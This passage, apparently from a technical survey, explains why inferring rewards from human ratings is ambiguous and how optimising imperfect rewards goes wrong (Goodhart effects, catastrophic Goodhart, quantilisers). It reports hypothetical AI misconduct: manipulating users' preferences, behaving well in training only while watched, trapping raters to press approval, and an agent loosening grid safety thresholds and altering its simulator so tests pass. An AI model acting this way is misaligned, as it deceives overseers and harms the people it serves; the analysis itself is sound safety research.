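All five accounts predict the rater's choices perfectly, but they would lead an AI system to give different answers. If the rater is never wrong, the system should give the answers the rater picked, including the wrong total. If the rater is always wrong, it should give the answers the rater rejected, and if the rater is indifferent, any answer is equally good. Only the "sometimes fooled" account leads to the right total, the short reply about the pharmacy and the truth about antibiotics. Ordinary reward-model training is in effect based on the "never wrong" account with random noise added.

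Researchers already knew that behaviour doesn't fully determine a reward, but the ambiguities they knew of were less serious. Some, such as the unknown scale of the rewards, don't affect how options rank. Others disappear if the observer can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found remains even when the observer knows how the person would behave in every situation.

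They measure the possible loss as regret, the difference between the best result available and the result the AI system achieves. Using an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they show that a system with no information about the reward cannot guarantee less than half the worst possible regret. Suppose one of two answers is worth 1 and the other −1, and the system has no information about which is which. Giving the wrong answer produces a regret of 2. Tossing a coin produces a regret of 1 on average, and no other method can guarantee less.

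### Why the simplest account does not help

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out its planner and reward.

1. Every compatible account contains the person's whole behaviour, because running the planner on the reward reproduces it. No account can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
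2. The "never wrong", "always wrong" and "indifferent" accounts need only a few lines more than that. For "never wrong", the extra lines give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, then pick the action with the highest reward. These accounts are therefore among the simplest possible.
3. Reversing an account takes two minus signs, one on the reward and one inside the planner. Any sensible account is therefore almost exactly as simple as its reverse.

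A preference for simplicity thus can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposites.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account would be much longer than the three crude ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each setting. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and in an experiment on Allais's puzzle, some participants changed their minds about this after hearing an argument. The case against simplicity holds even if the conjecture is false, because the reversed account is enough to establish it.

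The proof depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is a single character and every rival is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore have to assume a language in which steps such as "put a minus sign in front" are short to write, as they are in ordinary languages. They considered counting a program's running time as well as its length, but that didn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three crude accounts, but probably not mixtures that use one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

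### What normative assumptions would look like

Yet people work out every day what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they could not have learned from observation alone. These "normative assumptions", as they call them, are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

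Their example is a poker hand. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money, and call because Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win a large pot, and call because his confidence suggests that he does have them. Both explanations fit her call, but they attribute exactly opposite rewards to her.

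Looking inside Alice's head might settle the matter. If she were a computer program, one version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and the other from Bob's manner. An observer could tell which version was running only if they knew that the variable labelled "cards" represented cards. Nobody has such labels for a human brain. In practice, people would watch what Alice does when she already knows Bob's hand, and they would use normative assumptions to interpret that behaviour too.

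A useful assumption would be that when people change a verdict after checking the facts, the later verdict is closer to what they want. Suppose the rater in the table adds up the bill and then switches to the clumsy answer. The "never wrong" account can still fit this if the rater values neatness before checking and accuracy afterwards, but the assumption rules that out. Bernheim and Rangel make the same kind of judgement when they discard choices that people made while misunderstanding their options.

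Other assumptions that sound safe would mislead here, such as the assumption that people usually choose what is better for them. It would favour the reversed account, on which the rater chose the better answer in two cases out of three, over the "sometimes fooled" account, on which the rater did so in only one. The assumption would work better on an ordinary sample of comparisons in which most verdicts were sound.

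Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that the same ambiguity gives an AI system a reason to manipulate people. For example, a system might assign a 95% probability that only a person's original wants count, and a 5% probability that whatever the person wants after manipulation counts too. If it leaves the person alone, it can achieve 10 units of value. If it persuades the person to want something very easy to supply, it achieves 100 by the new wants and still 9 by the old ones. The expected value of manipulation is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 9 = 13.55, which is more than 10, so the system manipulates the person even though, by its own estimate, the new wants probably don't count.

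### How much a slightly wrong model of error costs

Armstrong and Mindermann assume nothing about the planner. In practice, researchers who infer rewards assume a particular planner, usually a noisily rational one, and hope that it is close enough. Their field, inverse reinforcement learning, mostly studies people's actions in a sequence of situations. Comparisons between answers are a simple special case.

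*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how the error in an inferred reward depends on the error in the assumed planner. It measures the planner's error as the KL divergence between the person's actual choice probabilities and those the assumed planner predicts, and the reward's error as the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

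Hong and colleagues prove a worst-case result for actions that can vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of recorded actions and any divergence, however small, there is a possible person who differs from the model by less than that and whose reward the observer gets badly wrong. In their example, a person choosing a number between 0 and 1 values low numbers, but also places a very high value on a tiny range of numbers next to 1. The range is so narrow that the person's overall behaviour barely differs from the model. If the only recorded choice falls inside it, however, the observer concludes that the person loves high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the person has to differ from the model exactly where the observer happens to have data.

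They then prove a more hopeful result under two assumptions. The first is that a single reward fits the data best. The second is strong log-concavity, which means that as the reward parameters vary, the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Informally, if raising a reward has made someone less likely to choose an action, raising it further must not make them more likely to choose it. The average squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the divergence. Cutting the divergence by three quarters therefore halves the bound on the error itself.

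Log-concavity can fail even for sensible behaviour. Suppose one path leads to the better of two prizes, worth θ and 10 − θ, while another path is worth 6. The first path is better only when θ is below 4 or above 6, so raising θ makes it first less attractive and then more attractive.

Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship in simulations. In small grid worlds, simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping off course, or cared too little about later rewards. In a game called Lunar Lander, ten real people tried to steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and many crashed early because they allowed too little for gravity. The researchers trained a model to imitate these people, and the observer had to infer the pad's position from the model's play. As they moved the observer's assumed planner step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the estimate of the pad's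 position improved steadily. This is encouraging, but the observer had only one number to infer, and the researchers improved its planner by mixing in the behaviour it was meant to explain, which an observer who doesn't know how people err can't do.

Skalse and Abate (2024) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two rewards by how similarly they rank possible ways of behaving. A distance of 0 means the same order, 1 means the opposite order, and unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward does little harm as measured by the other.

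By this measure, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount rate, which sets how much later rewards count, can make the inferred reward differ from the true reward by at least 0.5. For example, suppose someone can take a short route worth 8, or a long route that gives a reward of 0 on the first step and 10 on the second. If each step of delay reduces a reward to 90% of its value, the long route is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the person takes it. For a second person, the long route gives 90 on the first step and −90 on the second. At the same discount rate, that route is worth 90 − 0.9 × 90 = 9, so this person behaves identically.

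An observer who wrongly assumes 95% can't tell these two people apart. At 95%, the long route is worth 9.5 under the first person's reward but only 90 − 0.95 × 90 = 4.5 under the second's, so the best route differs between the two rewards. Whatever reward the observer infers will be wrong for at least one of the two people. A closer guess at the discount rate doesn't prevent this. If the observer assumes 90.1%, the same problem arises when the first step pays 1,800 and the second costs 1,990.

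Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for observers who are wrong about what people expect their actions to do. Suppose someone on a grid thinks that stepping right is equally likely to take them straight right or to either diagonal. One reward pays 1 for all three outcomes. Another pays 2 for each diagonal and −1 for going straight right. Both average 1, so the person steps right in either case. An observer who assumes that steps always go straight would expect the person to step right under the first reward and the opposite way under the second. An observer will likewise misread what a rater wants if the rater believes that antibiotics cure colds and the observer assumes the rater knows they don't.

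By contrast, if a single rationality parameter β applies everywhere, a wrong value for it does no harm by this measure, because it only changes the scale of the inferred reward. This doesn't hold for raters who are careful with one kind of answer and careless with another.

### Why the two results differ

The two theorems are compatible, as a small example shows. Suppose a correct answer is worth 0.1 more than an agreeable one, and raters add 0.2 for agreement. With β = 1, an unbiased rater would pick the correct answer 52.5% of the time, while the biased raters pick it 47.5%. The divergence is about 0.005. The inferred gap between the answers is wrong by 0.2, so the squared error is 0.04, which is almost exactly the limit that Hong and colleagues' bound allows. The error is small by their standard but the largest possible by Skalse and Abate's, because the inferred reward ranks the two answers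 the wrong way round.

How bad that is depends on what else is at stake. Choosing the agreeable answer loses only 0.1, but if these are the only two answers, that 0.1 is all a good choice could have gained.

The two papers differ on whether to assume a single best-fitting reward, as well as on how to measure error. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases. The two travellers show why this matters, since their rewards fit the same behaviour equally well. Skalse and Abate also call log-concavity an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues average over the data an observer is likely to see, while Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every reward that might be true. This includes rewards that few people would have, such as gaining 1,800 from one step of a walk and losing 1,990 on the next. Skalse and Abate accept that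 excluding such rewards might restore some guarantees, provided that the true reward is not excluded.

Hong and colleagues' formulas can also be too loose to be reassuring. One bounds how much a wrong discount rate can change behaviour. With five possible moves, rewards of up to 3, a true discount rate of 97% and an assumed one of 98%, it guarantees only that the divergence is below 500. So for short-sightedness, the evidence that small errors have small effects comes mainly from the simulations. A reward model for language is even further from meeting the theorem's conditions, because it is a large neural network, and two such networks can give identical scores with very different parameters.

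In the talk *Optimized Misalignment* (2023), Anca Dragan, who worked on the more hopeful paper, called the noisily rational model behind RLHF "completely wrong" but sometimes useful. Dragan said log-concavity "probably is not true of human behavior, but almost". Skalse and Abate's results make that "almost" hard to rely on, because an almost correct model of behaviour can still lead to the wrong ranking.

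### When irrational behaviour reveals more

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied what an observer could learn from a biased person if it knew the person's bias. They used simulated people because nobody can check an inferred reward against a real person's true reward. Even if experimenters asked people for their rewards, interpreting the answers would require assumptions about bias.

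Each simulated person was a perfectly rational planner with one part of its calculation changed. Some chose partly at random, overestimated their control over events or expected good luck. Others weighed losses more heavily than gains, cared mainly about the best moment of an experience, or looked only a few steps ahead. The simulations used 20 randomly generated environments. For every bias except loss aversion, which was based on prospect theory, there was at least one strength at which an observer with enough data learned more about the person's preferences than it could from a rational person.

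A driving simulation shows how planning less far ahead can make a driver's preferences easier to infer. The simulated driver has to merge into a lane between two other cars, and an observer tries to infer which of four possible rewards the driver has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever the reward. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges, unless they care a great deal about speed. Then they swerve off the road to overtake, and the observer can infer that they value speed highly.

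| Steps the driver plans ahead | Typical probability the observer gives to the true reward |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

(These are geometric means calculated from the scores Chan and colleagues report.) Guessing among four rewards would also give 25%, so the most far-sighted driver's behaviour revealed almost nothing about its reward.

Random errors can be informative too. Someone who always picks the better of two answers reveals which one they prefer, but not by how much. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the size of a preference from how often people pick the answer they like less.

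The benefit disappears if the observer gets the kind of bias wrong. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat systematically biased people as noisily rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby prize because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider the larger, distant one. An observer who assumes the person makes only random mistakes concludes that the nearby prize must be worth nearly as much to them as the distant one, or more. Assuming the wrong kind of bias reduced accuracy by far more than accuracy varied between correctly modelled biases.

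Observers who assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength often did much better than those who treated the mistakes as noise, as did observers who confused two forms of short-sightedness. But an observer still needs to know that a driver is short-sighted, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they can't learn this from behaviour alone.

### People who are still learning

These results all treat the person's planner as fixed, although people often discover what they like by trying things. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone learn. For example, a film service might try to work out the tastes of a viewer who is still exploring genres. The viewer finds out how good each film was, but the service sees only which films the viewer chose.

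What the observer can infer depends on how the viewer learns. Suppose the observer knows only that the viewer's average shortfall, compared with always choosing the best genre, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then assume that the viewer's latest choice is the favourite, which does almost as well as the viewer does. But the observer may never learn anything about the other genres. A viewer who watches only thrillers could like every genre equally or hate everything else, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method of inference can remove this ambiguity.

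The observer can learn more if the viewer keeps choosing noisily, with a known β, while their own estimates of each genre approach the truth. The share of choices that goes to each genre then determines every genre's reward, up to a constant added to all of them. With β = 1, a viewer who settles on 60% thrillers, 30% comedies and 10% documentaries values thrillers above comedies by log(60/30) ≈ 0.69 and above documentaries by log(60/10) ≈ 1.79. If the viewer learns reasonably fast, the observer's average error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of choices it has seen. The guarantee is weaker for genres the viewer rarely picks, and it doesn't apply until the viewer has tried every genre.

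These guarantees assume that the viewer's mistakes fade over time because the viewer experiences the consequences. That may be reasonable for films, but it is much less so for a rater who picks the neat bill, moves on to the next comparison and never finds out that the total was wrong by twelve pounds. That rater's choices would converge on a stable pattern that still included the error in judgement.

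### What the proofs leave possible

Armstrong and Mindermann regard their theorem as "no reason for despair", because there are many options between assuming nothing about the planner and assuming noisy rationality. They hope that a few modest assumptions would let an observer infer the rest from data. An early attempt by Rohin Shah and colleagues in 2019 to learn people's biases from their behaviour across similar tasks had limited success. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's team concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

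Developers have prior knowledge for some tasks. Where raters can check the facts, developers can reasonably assume that raters who check them judge better than those who don't. Comparing the two groups' verdicts then gives an estimate of the bias. Chan and colleagues' simulations suggest that even a rough estimate could be useful. Developers would need other grounds for applying the estimate from one kind of question to another.

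Where nobody can check the answer, developers can still limit the damage from a wrong assumption. Skalse and Abate suggest combining behaviour with other sources of data, examining inferred rewards before relying on them, and using optimisation methods that allow for errors in the reward. After years of slow progress on modelling people by hand, Dragan hoped that what large AI models have learned about human behaviour might help. Such a model could supply plausible guesses about which biases affect people's behaviour. But it would have learned these from what people have written about one another's mistakes, so its guesses would reflect people's normative assumptions as well as their observations.

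None of these methods can find a preference that doesn't exist. All the theorems except Armstrong and Mindermann's treat one reward as the true one, and even theirs is about which reward an observer should infer. If someone picks one goldfish poem today and the other tomorrow, an observer who assumes a fixed reward and random noise will report a small preference or none. An observer who assumes that tastes change will report two different preferences. Both conclusions can fit the choices, and there may be no fact about the person that makes either right.

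## Proofs about maximising an imperfect reward

In point 20 of *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues informally that a system that learned human ratings perfectly, and maximised them perfectly, would kill the people who gave them. His premise is that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The model that best predicts their ratings must also predict those errors, so it gives high scores to whatever fools the raters.

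The antibiotics example has already shown that the judgement error in the first half of this argument can happen. The second half is harder to accept. In the 2023 dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant asks why a reward model that is "a little off, in a predictable direction" should cause a catastrophe rather than just lose some value. The other answers that a model would be fine if it were only slightly wrong in every situation, but that human ratings are far from what people want in many situations, especially those a powerful optimiser would bring about.

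The questioner offers a counterexample from ordinary life. At 20, they tried to maximise the number of pages they read each day and drifted towards light, easy books, even though they weren't in a strange new situation. But the example fits the reply better than it first seems to, because pages per day was already a bad measure of the value of light books.

In the dialogue's lethal cases, a system pursues high ratings as a goal and might lock its raters into mechanical suits that keep pressing the thumbs-up button. The questioner expects training to prevent this, since raters would strongly mark down any such behaviour in a simulation. The reply is that a system that accurately understood its own training would behave well in the simulation because it would know that real people outside were giving the ratings. Once it could reach those people, the same goal would lead it to lock them into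 the suits.

### Whether a trained system pursues its reward

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) disputes the assumption behind these cases, arguing that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. When a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, it is responding to rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those responses. The robot may later work out that pressing a button delivers the reward, but training has never strengthened any tendency to seek the button. If the robot has come to care about tidying, it even has a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would retrain the robot to care about something else.

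Turner argues that training selects for systems that earn high reward, but just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward during training, such as getting rubbish into the bin. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce people whose overriding aim is to do so.

Turner restricts the argument to a family of training methods that includes PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT. Turner had not worked out what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model, and also accepts that some people value reward for its own sake, so AI systems might too.

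This objection weakens the story about mechanical suits, in which a system has to keep pursuing high ratings in situations unlike its training. It weakens the antibiotics example much less. Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring answer, and reinforcement learning makes answers that agree with the user more common if they score higher, whether or not the language model has reward as a goal. Most proofs about imperfect rewards concern this kind of selection, and they apply to real training only to the extent that training raises the score.

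### Error on every answer and error on average

The dialogue's claim about approximations has an exact version. Let V(a) be the true value of an answer a, and U(a) its learned score. Suppose that no score is wrong by more than ε. Let a\* be the best answer and â the one with the highest score. Then:

$$V(\hat a) \ge U(\hat a) - \varepsilon \ge U(a^*) - \varepsilon \ge V(a^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no answer outscores â. Maximising the score therefore loses at most 2ε. The loss can be that large. If ε is 0.1, an answer worth 1 and an answer worth 0.8 may both score 0.9, so maximising the score may pick the worse answer and lose 0.2.

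Only differences between scores matter, so the limit only has to hold after adding some constant to every score. In the antibiotics example, the agreeing answer scores 1.5 too high and the correcting answer scores what it is worth. Subtracting 0.75 from both scores leaves each wrong by 0.75, so the loss can be at most 1.5, and it is actually 1.

Both the reward model's error in predicting raters' valuations and the raters' own errors of judgement count towards ε. If the model predicts those valuations to within 0.1, and they are within 0.3 of the true value, then ε is at most 0.4 and the loss is at most 0.8. More comparisons from the same raters can reduce only the model's prediction error.

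Where preferences are unsettled, there may be no true value for the score to be close to. In the dialogue, Alice asks for a "flurgle" without knowing whether she means a chair, a petunia or a volcano. Bob hands her a petunia, which is one of the things she might have meant, but that doesn't make it what she wants.

Tests on held-out pairs measure a reward model's average performance, and a small average error gives no guarantee like the one above. Suppose that out of a million equally likely answers, 999,999 have exactly the right score, somewhere between 0 and 1. The remaining answer is worthless but scores 10. The mean error is 10/1,000,000 = 0.00001. A search for the highest-scoring answer among the million will always pick the worthless one, but a test of 10,000 random pairs has only a 2% chance of including it.

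Best-of-n picks this response whenever it appears among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ. The probability is 0.1% for n = 1,000 and 63% for n = 1,000,000, so good results at every n up to 1,000 would not show that n = 1,000,000 is safe.

With a KL penalty, the change is more sudden. At optimisation strength t = 1, training multiplies the overrated answer's weight by e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000, but the policy still gives that answer at most about 2% of the time. At t = 2, the factor is e²⁰ ≈ 485 million, and the policy gives the overrated answer more than 98% of the time.

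### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

In the regressional kind, the measure M is the goal G plus random noise:

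$$M = G + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{noise} \sim \text{Normal}(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

An answer with a very high score is probably good, but it has probably also been lucky. Suppose that G is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance s², and that the noise is independent of it with μ = 0. The expected true value of an answer that scores m is then:

$$E[G \mid M = m] = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2}\, m$$

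If the two variances are equal, half the apparent gain is noise. With both variances at 1, the highest-scoring of 10 answers has an average score of about 2.2 and an average true value of about 1.1. For the highest-scoring of 1,000, the averages are about 4.6 and 2.3. Stronger selection still produces better answers on average, even though the scores of the selected answers overstate their value.

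*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, calls this the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' rule says how much to discount each score. The discount doesn't change which answer wins if every score is equally noisy, but it can if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose true values and noise are normally distributed with mean 0, and true values have a variance of 1. If a familiar answer scores 3 with a noise variance of 1, and a strange one scores 4 with a noise variance of 3, their expected values are 3 × ½ = 1.5 and 4 × ¼ = 1, so the familiar answer is the better choice.

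Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional effect the most fundamental because no inexact measure can avoid it. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether Goodhart's law was about this effect at all, and indeed nothing in the example collapses.

In the extremal kind, selection moves into a region where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Suppose an explanation with x worked examples is worth x − x²/10, because each one helps but too many obscure the point. Raters have only compared explanations with up to two examples, and the reward model has learned to score them 0.8x, which is always within 0.1 of their true worth. The best explanation has five examples and is worth 2.5. One with ten examples is worth 0 but scores 8, and one with twenty is worth −20 but scores 16. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe cases in which the world itself behaves differently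 beyond some point, as wind speeds do above the layer of air nearest the ground.

The causal kind occurs when someone acts on the measure, or on something that goes along with it, without affecting the goal. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' grades by changing them, but the pupils learn nothing from this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) gives the example of a reward model that has learned to favour length, like the one in the pharmacy example. Optimisation then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

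In the adversarial kind, another agent with its own goals exploits the measure. According to a story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to use such strategies, and warned that the patterns they had measured might no longer hold once models could.

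### Rare but very large errors

Noise does little harm in the regressional example partly because normally distributed errors are almost never huge. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage from optimising a measure depends critically on how often the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is very large. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful.

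Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether a KL penalty prevents this. They write the learned score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct) as t grows, as with stock market returns. Normal distributions are light-tailed.

Their main theorem is that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policies have an average score as high as you like while K is as close to zero as you like. The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high threshold s and raising the total probability of answers that score above s to c/s, for some constant c. Since these answers score more than s, they add at least about c to the average. K rises by roughly (c/s) × log((c/s)/p), where p is the original probability of scoring above s. With heavy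 tails, log(1/p) grows more slowly than s, so this increase approaches zero as s rises.

Here is how that works with c = 10, for a heavy tail where p = 1/s² and a light one where p = e^(−s):

| Tail | Threshold s | New probability of scoring above s | Rise in average score | KL divergence K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 1,000 | 1% | 20 | 0.08 |
| Heavy | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 20 | 0.00015 |
| Light | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 9.9 |
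| Light | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 10.0 |

In the second row, the policy behaves as before 99,999 times out of 100,000. If the true value is light-tailed, its average barely moves, even though the average score has gone up by 20. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", a term that requires only that the true value fail to improve. If the true value has a heavy lower tail, meaning that ordinary answers include rare disasters of enormous size, the same construction could produce a policy that does enormous harm on average while barely increasing K.

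Training won't necessarily find these policies. The score and K may instead grow together, and the true value may grow with them. Kwa and colleagues think failure is more likely when developers adjust the penalty to hold K at a fixed target. They argue that once the average score is very high, making rare exploits more extreme raises it more than keeping ordinary answers good does. They present this argument as plausible but have not proved it.

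The problem can't arise if the reward has an upper limit. A real language model's scores always have a maximum, because it can give only finitely many answers of limited length, but the theorem still matters in practice if that maximum is enormous. Developers could also cap the scores, but a cap can introduce another error. For example, if a trading system's reward ignores profits and losses beyond a certain size, it penalises a ruinous loss no more than a loss at the cutoff.

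If V and X are instead light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the average true value grow without limit. When both are normal with variance 1, optimisation at strength t gives an average score of 2t, an average true value of t, and K = t², so true value accounts for half the gain in score and noise for the rest.

Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (words or parts of words), and also used Starling to score 16,000 answers written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on Llama's answers. The distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous because of one outlier.

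Since random samples reveal little about extreme scores, the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a K of about 13, yet its average score would rise by less than 0.03. This is very different from the heavy-tailed rows in the table. It is good evidence about those two models, but it has gaps. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and the researchers measured scores, not errors, though light-tailed scores make heavy-tailed errors unlikely because such errors would normally show up in the scores.

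### Whether errors are independent of true value

Together, the light-tailed theorem and these measurements would imply that overoptimisation never happens, but Gao and colleagues had already measured it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors are not independent of true value, writing that independence "seems to be violated in practice".

Requiring scores to be right on average is not enough. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 for middling answers, those with V between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. At every level of true value the average error is zero. But middling answers have by far the best chance of a very high score, so strong selection ends up choosing them, and the true value stops improving. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit of its average as 0. Their formula actually leads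 to 1, because the better of the middling answers need slightly less luck, but either way it stops rising.)

Judgement error often violates independence more directly. In the antibiotics example, only the worse answer is overrated, so a large positive error is a sign of a bad answer. Other biases may be closer to independent, as a taste for neat layout would be if neat bills were no more likely than messy ones to contain mistakes.

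The normal case shows how much this matters. If V and X are jointly normal, optimisation at strength t changes the average true value by:

$$t \times \big(\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Cov}(V, X)\big)$$

Independence makes the covariance zero, so the true value rises. If raters add more than 1 point for each point by which an answer gets worse, the covariance outweighs the variance and optimisation lowers the true value, even though the errors are light-tailed. (Shapira and colleagues' work on sycophancy also involves a covariance.)

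A KL penalty still limits the damage here. When V is light-tailed, a policy with a small K can't move the average of V far in either direction, however the errors arise. If V is normal with variance 1 under the starting policy, its average can't rise or fall by more than √(2K), which is 1 for K = 0.5 and 4 for K = 8. So a small K protects against large losses from judgement error, but it also prevents large gains.

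### Catastrophe under a fixed objective

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies when maximising an imperfect objective leads to outcomes far worse than doing nothing useful. The objective rewards outcomes regardless of how the agent achieves them. The designer fixes it before the agent learns how its environment works. Once the agent has learned this, it maximises the objective exactly.

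They define performance as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between two levels. The higher level is that of a robot with random controls, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The lower level is that of a superintelligent robot with a random reward, which would do everything it could to reach outcomes that score highly, and these might look nothing like the present world. The robot with random controls stays above the threshold, so the danger comes from competence.

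The main theorem says how much information about the designer's preferences an objective must contain to keep performance above the threshold. In the paper's simplest case, each outcome is safe with probability p, and the agent can attain any particular outcome with probability a, all independently. For the agent's outcome to be safe with probability at least v, where v is greater than p, the objective must contain at least this many bits:

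$$\frac{1}{a}\left[v \log_2 \frac{v}{p} + (1 - v) \log_2 \frac{1 - v}{1 - p}\right]$$

The part in square brackets is roughly the information needed to point to a safe outcome. Dividing by a makes it much larger, because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable and has to provide alternatives.

Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe and the designer wants a safe result half the time. The bracket is then about 4 bits. For a language model that will receive one of a million equally likely prompts, *a* is one in a million, and the objective needs 4 million bits if nothing learned about one prompt carries over to another. If an agent in a complicated environment could attain any exact course of events only one time in a billion, the objective would need 4 billion bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit.

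Marklund and colleagues think realistic requirements are far higher. For an agent that maintains a company's software, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need to list millions or billions of outcomes. In their example, such an agent manages the code for an energy grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so its code still passes. A designer who foresaw this could forbid it, but there are too many possible failures to list all in advance.

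The most doubtful assumption is that the designer can infer nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another. Someone who objects to one city-wide blackout, for example, will object to the next. A second theorem therefore groups outcomes into clusters. Outcomes in the same cluster have the same value, and the values of different clusters are independent. The formula is the same, except that it uses the probability of attaining the most attainable cluster. Marklund and colleagues argue that this probability will still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. Their argument is less convincing for broad clusters. If "the agent switches itself off and life goes on as before" formed a single cluster that was almost always attainable, the factor 1/a would fall to about 1 and the requirement to a few bits.

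Information from every source counts in the theorem too. Developers build reward models from language models already trained on a vast amount of human writing, so the comparisons don't have to supply all the bits. Nobody has measured how many bits a safe objective needs or how many a modern reward model contains, so the theorem shows how catastrophe could happen but doesn't establish that current systems meet its conditions.

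Another theorem in the paper, Goldilocks' Law, concerns weaker optimisation. It shows that however few bits of information the designer can supply, some objective, optimised with some limited strength, does better than an uninformed policy. The theorem assumes only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. It doesn't provide a way to find the right strength or to tell whether a designer's actual objective is suitable.

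The results don't cover objectives that designers keep correcting while the agent acts, a remedy that Marklund and colleagues suggest. They also don't cover systems that developers train, freeze and then deploy, unless those systems behave as if they were maximising a fixed objective. Turner's objection gives some reason to doubt that they behave this way.

Later in 2026, the same researchers proposed a different measure in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. It compares the agent's performance with the values of two outcomes: what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, and a course of events unrelated to human preferences. In the game Minecraft, the first outcome might be a city that players have built and keep improving, and the second a world of randomly placed blocks. In a small grid example, the two values are 7.8 and 0. An agent that scored 7 would have done some harm, while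 one that scored 1 would have undone most of what people had gained. Reporting only how far performance falls short of the best possible does not distinguish a catastrophe from a lesser harm, such as a robot knocking over a vase.

### Sampling from the top instead of maximising

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser as a way to limit optimisation. It ranks ordinary behaviour by score, then picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 10%, it picks from the best-scoring tenth of what people or the starting policy would do. At q = 100% it imitates ordinary behaviour, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions that ordinary behaviour includes.

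*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out a guarantee that limits the harm a score leaves out. A quantiliser takes each action at most 1/q times as often as it occurs in ordinary behaviour, so if that harm averages k under ordinary behaviour, it averages at most k/q under the quantiliser.

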